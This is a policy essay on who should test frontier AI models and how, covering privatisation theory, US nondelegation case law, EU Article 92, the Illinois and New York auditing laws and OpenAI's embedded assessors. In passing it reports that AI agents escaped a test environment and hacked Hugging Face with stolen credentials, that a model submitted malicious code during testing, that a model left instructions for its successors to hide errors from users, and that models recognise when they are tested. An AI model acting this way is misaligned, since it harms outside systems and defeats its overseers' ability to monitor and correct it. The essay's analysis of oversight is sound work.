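The outcome was much worse at a detention centre in New Jersey run by ESMOR, which had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could still hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

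ESMOR had also broken the contract by not training its guards properly, and the federal immigration service had not done all it could to enforce it. The breach counts against the contractor, but the poor enforcement also weakens the case for having the same service run the centre itself. An agency that doesn't fully enforce a training requirement on a company might not train its own guards well either.

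In their model, Hart and colleagues first assume that politicians act in the public interest. When they relax this assumption, corruption and patronage have opposite effects. A politician who takes bribes prefers to privatise, because a company will pay more for a secure contract than a warden will pay for a job the government can take away. But one who needs the votes of public-sector unions prefers to keep the work in-house, perhaps with more staff than it needs.

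Testing AI models resembles both buying weapons and running prisons. Innovation matters, as Hadfield and Clark stress, but a contract can't easily specify how hard an evaluator should look for dangerous behaviour. If officials can plant weaknesses in a model and count how many the evaluator finds, they can buy testing much as they buy weapons. But if they have to trust that the search was thorough, an evaluator on a fixed fee can save money by stopping early. Schools have a similar mixture of valuable innovation and harmful cost-cutting, and Hart and colleagues found that their main results gave no clear answer there.

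Deciding what to do about a dangerous model is like conducting foreign policy, which some argue should stay inside government. Nobody can specify in a contract what the government will want in the future, so a contractor could charge it every time it changed its mind.

### Acts that only the state can perform

*The Case Against Privatization* (2013), by the legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, argues that private companies cannot carry out some of the state's decisions at all, because what they do doesn't count as the state's act. Dorfman and Harel therefore disagree with the economic argument that a company should run prisons if it would run them better than the government.

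Dorfman and Harel argue that a company running a private prison conforms to the state's order but does not execute it. Similarly, if a court sentences a thief to a year's confinement and a neighbour locks the thief in a cellar for a year, the thief has suffered what the court ordered, but the state has not punished anyone. Their other premise is that force in punishment is justified by the purpose of condemning the crime, and that only the state can achieve this purpose. They argue similarly that mercenaries cannot fight for a political community's public good in the way its own soldiers can.

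The premise about purpose is plausible for punishment but hard to extend to most safety work. A boiler pressure test does not condemn anyone, and its result is the same whoever performs it. The best objection to the other premise is that a contractor, unlike the neighbour, has instructions and supervisors. One Tennessee prison contract that Hart and colleagues examined required three government employees, including a monitor, to be permanently on site. It is not obvious why the state would also have to pay the guards' wages for their actions to count as its own. A public guard who ignores the warden seems to represent the state less well than a contractor's guard who follows the rules.

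In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) made a broader argument that applies more readily to inspection. They think privatisation cuts citizens off from decision-making, which weakens political engagement and the sense of shared responsibility for what the state does. This assumes that citizens have a real connection to what public agencies decide, but some agencies offer little. A secret government test gives citizens less to argue about than a private audit that anyone can read.

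The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argued in *The Privatized State* (2020) that a government that has privatised many of its functions cannot rule legitimately. Following Kant, she holds that people are free only if no private person can decide alone what rights others have. Laws always leave gaps, so whoever applies them partly decides what people's rights are. Public officials can do this in everyone's name if they work within the right institutions, but a private company imposes its own will. Cordelli therefore compares widespread privatisation to a return to the state of nature, the condition without government that Kant thought people had a duty to leave. According to Stilz, in *Book Review*, Cordelli wants constitutional limits on privatisation and wants public bureaucracies to behave less like markets.

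Each step of this argument can be challenged. Freedom in Kant's sense is not all that matters, and a prisoner might reasonably prefer a decent private prison to a brutal public one. In *Debating Privatization*, Heath criticises philosophers for using very general arguments against all privatisation, when some privatisations since the 1980s have gone well and others badly. The point about gaps in the law is right, but the gaps vary in size, and a contractor that adds up figures decides much less than one that judges whether a risk is acceptable.

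The most serious objection is that public officials share some of contractors' problems. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by bureaucrats faces similar problems of legitimacy. Officials also make choices that no voter has approved, and the firms they regulate can capture them. They leave for better-paid jobs too, as FAA engineers have done. The imbalance in recruitment is severe in AI, where nearly 70% of people with new PhDs go directly into the private sector, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

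Cordelli can answer that her claim is about public officials working under the right conditions, and that bad agencies need reform. That is a fair reply about who has the authority to decide. It is less helpful for judging whether an inspector will find a crack in a wing. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strong for orders, penalties and decisions about how much danger the public should accept, but fairly weak for measurement.

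### How far US law lets private bodies govern

US courts make a similar distinction under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government power that Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, by agreement with representatives of the miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to companies regulating their own competitors. Four years later, it upheld a different coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

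The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to help pay for service to people who would otherwise lack it, and a private company prepares the financial projections behind the charge. According to the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Court allowed this because the company was "broadly subordinate" to the agency. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and gives it directions it must follow. The company makes no policy, and its projections have no effect until the agency has had a chance to revise them.

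In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could not reject a rule merely because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules, which satisfied the court on that point.

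In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled, as it had in 2024, that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority could not constitutionally investigate, search, fine and sue people without the approval of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can review a fine only after the Authority has finished its own process, and the fine normally takes effect in the meantime. In one case, the Authority's investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had been banned two weeks before. The vet was fined $5,000 and suspended for 14 months. The court compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and ticket them, with the police reviewing the tickets later.

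The Sixth Circuit has twice upheld the same horseracing safety law. In 2023 it reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control every aspect of enforcement, for instance by requiring the Authority to get approval before suing. *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the judges in the second ruling agreed unanimously that the Authority yields to the FTC and lacks the final say. The Fifth Circuit answers that Congress gave the enforcement powers to the Authority, and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute with a rule.

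The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit case, according to the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. Cato wants the justices to consider a further argument, that anyone who holds a continuing position with significant federal power is an officer of the United States, even at a private company. If so, the president, a court or the head of a department would have to appoint the Authority's directors, and none of them did.

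### The test for a licensed AI verifier

An AI verifier that only tests models and reports to officials should pass under either court's approach. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act come close to this, since they recommend corrections and leave it to federal officials to order them. The private company in the FCC case has a similar advisory role.

The bill's weak point is its definition of acceptable risk. A verifier that weighs a model's benefits against its dangers is making policy, whereas the Supreme Court described the FCC's contractor as "just doing arithmetic". This probably wouldn't be fatal as long as an official could reject the verifier's judgement before it took legal effect. It would be much riskier for Congress to forbid a model's release until a private verifier approved it, with no way for the government to overrule a refusal.

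Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have more trouble in court, because they could write rules and fine their clients. The rules would probably survive if an agency could change them. The fines might survive in the Sixth Circuit, but the Fifth Circuit would want the agency to control investigations and penalties from the start. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the horseracing Authority from FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hadfield and Freedman cite as a precedent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors for cause, and withdraw its role. The Federal Trade Commission has none of these powers over the Authority. The court expressed no opinion on whether even FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

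This doctrine limits what Congress can delegate, so state laws like those in Illinois and California would face different challenges, mainly under state constitutions and the right to due process. The doctrine also has an important gap, because courts ask whether an agency has the legal power to overrule a private body but pay little attention to whether it has staff who can judge when to do so. An agency with no AI experts could satisfy the Constitution by approving whatever the verifier sent it.

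### Public testers that have to ask

Britain and the United States have both set up public bodies that could supply this expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models with its own technical staff. It started without any legal power to demand access to a model and has depended on developers' agreement. Testing by public employees can also go wrong. In July 2026, a model the institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project.

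The US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, also works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway argues that CAISI's work may be rigorous but is not independent of the industry. The center mostly tests for threats to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons, and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, that could repeat companies' safety tests and publish the results.

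Public employment removes one conflict of interest, since the developer doesn't pay the testers' salaries. The developer also cannot dismiss CAISI's staff, but under a voluntary agreement it could decline to send them the next model, and CAISI's managers know that. METR is in much the same position, because it refuses the companies' money but still needs their models.

The US government has begun to expand this voluntary approach. Hatheway reports that in early May the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and industry executives, which would look for ways to give the government early access to new models. A review would not necessarily stop a release. The administration promised a voluntary assessment regime in its June order, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it was facing criticism for keeping the details private. Secrecy may be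 reasonable for some tests, since publishing a method for getting weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. But to hold anyone to account, Congress and the public need to know which companies take part, what standard officials apply, and what happens when a model fails.

A public tester in the US would also find it hard to stay independent of the president. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, discusses the Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June 2026 against laws that protect the heads of independent executive agencies from dismissal. Congress might no longer be able to create an AI testing agency whose director could report an unwelcome finding without fear of being dismissed. That strengthens the argument for private verifiers, although a president who can dismiss the official who licenses them still has some influence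 over them.

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has given its regulator the power to demand access to AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The Commission can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

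According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the power took effect on 2 August 2026. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. They let the Commission demand much more than an ordinary customer's access, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code and the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them.

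The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use its ordinary procurement procedures. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. So the developer neither chooses the expert nor controls what the expert sees, and the findings go to a regulator that can fine the developer. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

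When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared owners, managers, staff or resources, but it does not have to reject an expert who has these ties. A complete ban would be difficult because few organisations can test these models and many of them already work with the developers. But an evaluator that hopes for work from OpenAI next year has a conflict of interest even if it has done no work for the company in the past 12 months, and the only safeguard against that is the duty to stay independent during the appointment.

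Article 92 also doesn't remove the incentive that worried Hart and colleagues. An expert whom the Commission pays a fixed price still keeps the money saved by testing less thoroughly. The Commission can respond by not hiring that expert again, provided its own staff can recognise shallow work.

Article 92 does not require the Commission to evaluate any model, let alone every model at regular intervals. It works more like a back-check than routine inspection, and developers will take it seriously only if they expect the Commission to use it. For most models, most of the time, the developer or someone it has hired will still do the testing.

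## The case for auditors hired by the developer, under law or by voluntary agreement

Developers will go on hiring most of the people who check them, so the terms of hiring matter a lot. Some reformers want AI auditing to become a regulated profession, like accountancy, and want the law to make developers hire a member of it. Others would rather let developers commit to outside checks voluntarily and work out the details with their evaluators. Either way, the developer chooses the auditor and usually pays it, so protection against the developer's influence has to come from rules about what the auditor can see and who decides what it publishes.

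### An auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for an auditing profession. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The other contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that could expect to do some of the auditing.

They define an audit as a rigorous outside check, using confidential information, of a developer's safety and security claims and of its practices against the relevant standards. They don't think more transparency would be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and it takes an expert to interpret them. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms.

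The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions, because a model might pass every test while the company runs a less restricted version internally or leaves the weights on a badly protected server.

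Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and will need research and trials first.

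A favourable report at AAL-1 therefore means that the auditor found no serious problem in what the company showed it. No audit that a developer can buy today would rule out deliberate concealment. Such audits can still be useful, since many safety failures probably come from haste and mistakes rather than fraud, but a government shouldn't treat a favourable report as proof that a model is safe.

Depending on the level, auditors might need access to a model's internals, its training process, governance records, data on how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. A few members of the team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI could summarise it for them. There is some evidence against relying on AI for this. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and another nonprofit went through OpenAI's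 records of an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The records were so extensive that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later said that these agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

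To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. The auditor would choose its own methods, and the developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held, because a model update can make an audit misleading within days.

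Under this proposal, a nonprofit would oversee the auditing profession, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's licensing scheme, but it gives the private side less power because auditors could not write rules for developers or fine them.

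Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Fathom's Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who used to work on nuclear safety, expects that anyone with enough expertise will have crossed paths with the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the auditor more independent. A ban on all such ties might leave no competent auditors to hire for the next few years.

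Evaluators have already adopted some professional rules. Several organisations voluntarily follow AEF-1, a standard with a list of questions for evaluators about the conditions of a test and their conflicts of interest. One is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. NPR reports that SecureBio used the standard to disclose how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio, which had already narrowed its assessment, got four. SecureBio could disclose the problem under the standard but had no power to insist on more time, which is the main reason some evaluators want a law.

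### What Illinois will require

Illinois has the first US law that makes frontier developers hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

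Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to check. Levi and colleagues think the audit covers the developer's obligations under the whole act, and the law firm Cooley reads it the same way. DLA Piper quotes the wording of the law and concludes that the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. From the quotation, DLA Piper's reading seems likely. If it is right, no auditor has to check whether a developer reported its accidents on time.

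A developer must state in its framework how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must then follow the framework. The auditor explains any failure to do so and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for carrying out the framework have the power to do it. Checking their power could be the most valuable part of the audit, because a company can have a sensible policy but ignore the person in charge of safety.

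However, the auditor checks the developer's conduct against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The second company will find it much easier to pass. The law requires frameworks to address certain subjects, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

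Auditors must be free of certain conflicts of interest and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. AI safety has few such standards or practices so far, so the quality of the first audits will depend largely on what evaluators agree on by 2028. But the legislature won't have to amend the law each time auditing methods improve.

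The law gives auditors stronger access than any voluntary arrangement does. It requires the developer to give the auditor all the materials it needs, and the auditor to follow the developer's security rules and keep its secrets.

The law is weaker on publication. According to DLA Piper, the developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible without revealing what they protect. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the law gives no state body an explicit right to read the full report, so officials may have trouble telling whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing failure.

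Developers have a reason to redact heavily. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests they consider which parts of the process legal privilege might cover. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it will prefer a cautiously worded report. Because the company also decides whom to hire next year, the auditor has a reason to write one.

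Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Most developers will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

### New York's bill and California's register

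New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would fix several of these weaknesses. It would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The verifier would also report, publicly or at least privately, where a framework is too vague to check, as with the promise to "consider appropriate measures". It would judge whether the developer's redactions in its published safety documents were legitimate, and report any statement to the public or the government about catastrophic risk that conflicted with its findings.

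Under the bill, the verifier itself would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The attorney general and the state office in charge could inspect the full report on request. Journalists probably could not, because the bill adds these reports to the records that agencies may withhold from the public. But an official with the power to sue could compare the summary with the full report, which Illinois does not guarantee.

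At first, a developer could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, it would have to choose one the state had accredited for its expertise and handling of conflicts of interest. The state could revoke accreditation, stop a verifier's employees from moving straight to a frontier developer, and specify how much access developers must give. The state would also have to review its regulations every year, partly to keep up with the science.

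California has so far organised the market for AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Its AB 1405 register can help officials and customers find out who does this work, but it doesn't address evaluators' fear of losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both the register and SB 813, the voluntary verification law, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether California should require the most powerful developers to have evaluators working inside the company, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

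### Why some people prefer voluntary commitments

A law that prescribed tests would have to say what a good test is, and nobody really knows yet. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet properly evaluate even the simplest AI systems, and that evaluations get less accurate as the systems become more complex. If a legislature had picked a set of tests in 2024, companies might still be running them on models that can recognise when they are being tested. A commentary in the National Law Review similarly argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

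Legally requiring audits can also make them worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. An engineer who sees an evaluator as a colleague may mention a concern that an auditor would not have known to ask about.

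Companies can also move much faster than legislatures. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors about nine weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring them in. The agreements cover models still in training. Voluntary access has also produced findings the industry might have preferred to avoid. METR's November 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

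This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against the laws legislators have proposed, because neither Illinois nor the New York bill prescribes any tests. They specify who must hire an auditor, what the auditor can see and who gets the report. Those rules should last longer than a list of tests, and New York's annual review would let officials update the rest. O'Shaughnessy's warning is harder to answer, though Bauer-Kahan thinks companies also run tests voluntarily just to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

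### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment is a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator tests whether the controls work as intended. Fourth, a committee of independent directors reads the internal and outside auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with their findings.

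Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. As the National Law Review pointed out, it also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It does state that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

It is better for an auditor to report to the board committee than only to managers, because directors can question the chief executive and impose consequences. These powers give the committee most of what Bovens requires of a forum. But the committee is part of the company. If an auditor finds that a profitable model is dangerous, the directors have to choose between safety and the company's revenue, and the accord does not require them to tell anyone outside that they faced this choice.

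### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In mid-September Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a separate deal to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Accenture stands to earn more if customers trust Anthropic's products, so an alarming safety report would hurt its other business. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this potential conflict of interest. An auditing profession modeled on accounting would normally limit such deals, since US law bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

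OpenAI made its promise under pressure, after revealing in July that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. On 12 September Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The table below relies largely on the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

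| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | A single run; narrower than METR had proposed |
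| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor training and correct bad behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, is a sensible place for auditors to look, but outsiders rarely see it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might never learn of this.

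Still, the assessors have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, although it can suggest others. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

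Thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main thing an Illinois auditor will check. OpenAI's assessors can look more closely than that auditor at how a model learned to behave, so the two approaches complement each other better than their supporters tend to suggest. Nobody is yet doing both kinds of assessment at the same company with a legal right to the evidence.

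In early December Apollo complained publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start, and that talks were continuing. He said the assessors had OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side has publicly identified a particular request that OpenAI refused, which makes it hard to tell who is right.

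The two accounts may be compatible, since a single training run can be enormous and still be only one part of how a company builds a model. Apollo's assignment is much wider than that, because it is supposed to judge both whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use and whether training encouraged them to. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Under the Illinois law, an auditor in this position could at least point to the developer's duty to supply the necessary materials, whereas Apollo can only negotiate or complain.

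### Who controls the published findings

Developers used to tightly control what evaluators published. According to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI approved what evaluators published about unreleased models and had the final say over what went into its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Evaluators could publish freely only if they tested the released model on their own.

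Apollo's terms with OpenAI are considerably better. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and describe the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. That agreement is why Apollo could complain in public after less than three weeks.

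A stricter rule applies to anything Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored warnings about a model for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on rumour or one person's mistake. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but damaging account out of the report if Apollo can see no written record of the events.

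Transluce has less freedom, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often a company's most capable models, and customers and academics can't test them, so any result that Transluce doesn't publish is likely to stay private.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling on developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The signatories also want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, so that one group's silence would matter less. Two developers accept part of this in principle. According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence.

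Evaluators with full editorial control should still keep some things secret, such as instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but does less good when the finding is that managers ignored a warning. The Financial Express column suggests that an independent security expert should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should always include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This seems better than letting either side decide, because a developer has a reason to withhold too much and an evaluator might not recognise everything that should stay secret.

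### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees being willing to explain things to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

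Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three researchers warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

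OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI didn't say what the additional breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed with the letter's call to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors, which it did five weeks later.

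Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. A company has to be able to fire people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons for not publishing the details. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague for anyone to check, and Korbak says he never got a better one in private. The uncertainty harms auditing even if OpenAI was right, because an employee who doesn't know where cooperation with METR ended and misconduct began has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator.

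OpenAI's lists of approved employees could help with this, because somebody who follows a written procedure is harder to accuse of leaking. But the lists also let the company choose which employees the auditors hear from. Balesni, Korbak and Wang all regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was being negotiated when Altman had already promised more.

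According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for disclosing violations of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. But much of what an evaluator needs to hear is not about a violation. An engineer might explain that a test is less reliable than it looks, or that a team has stopped trusting one of its monitors. A law could protect those conversations by covering good-faith answers to an auditor's questions, whether or not they reveal a violation.

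### What evaluators say their tests cannot show

Even an evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish would be limited by the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the situations researchers tested. A chatbot that refuses to help with hacking in 1,000 test conversations might still help when working on its own in a company's computer system.

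Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. A good result might then show only that the model behaves well when watched. This is one reason to examine training records and internal use, as Apollo wants to do, rather than rely on staged tests.

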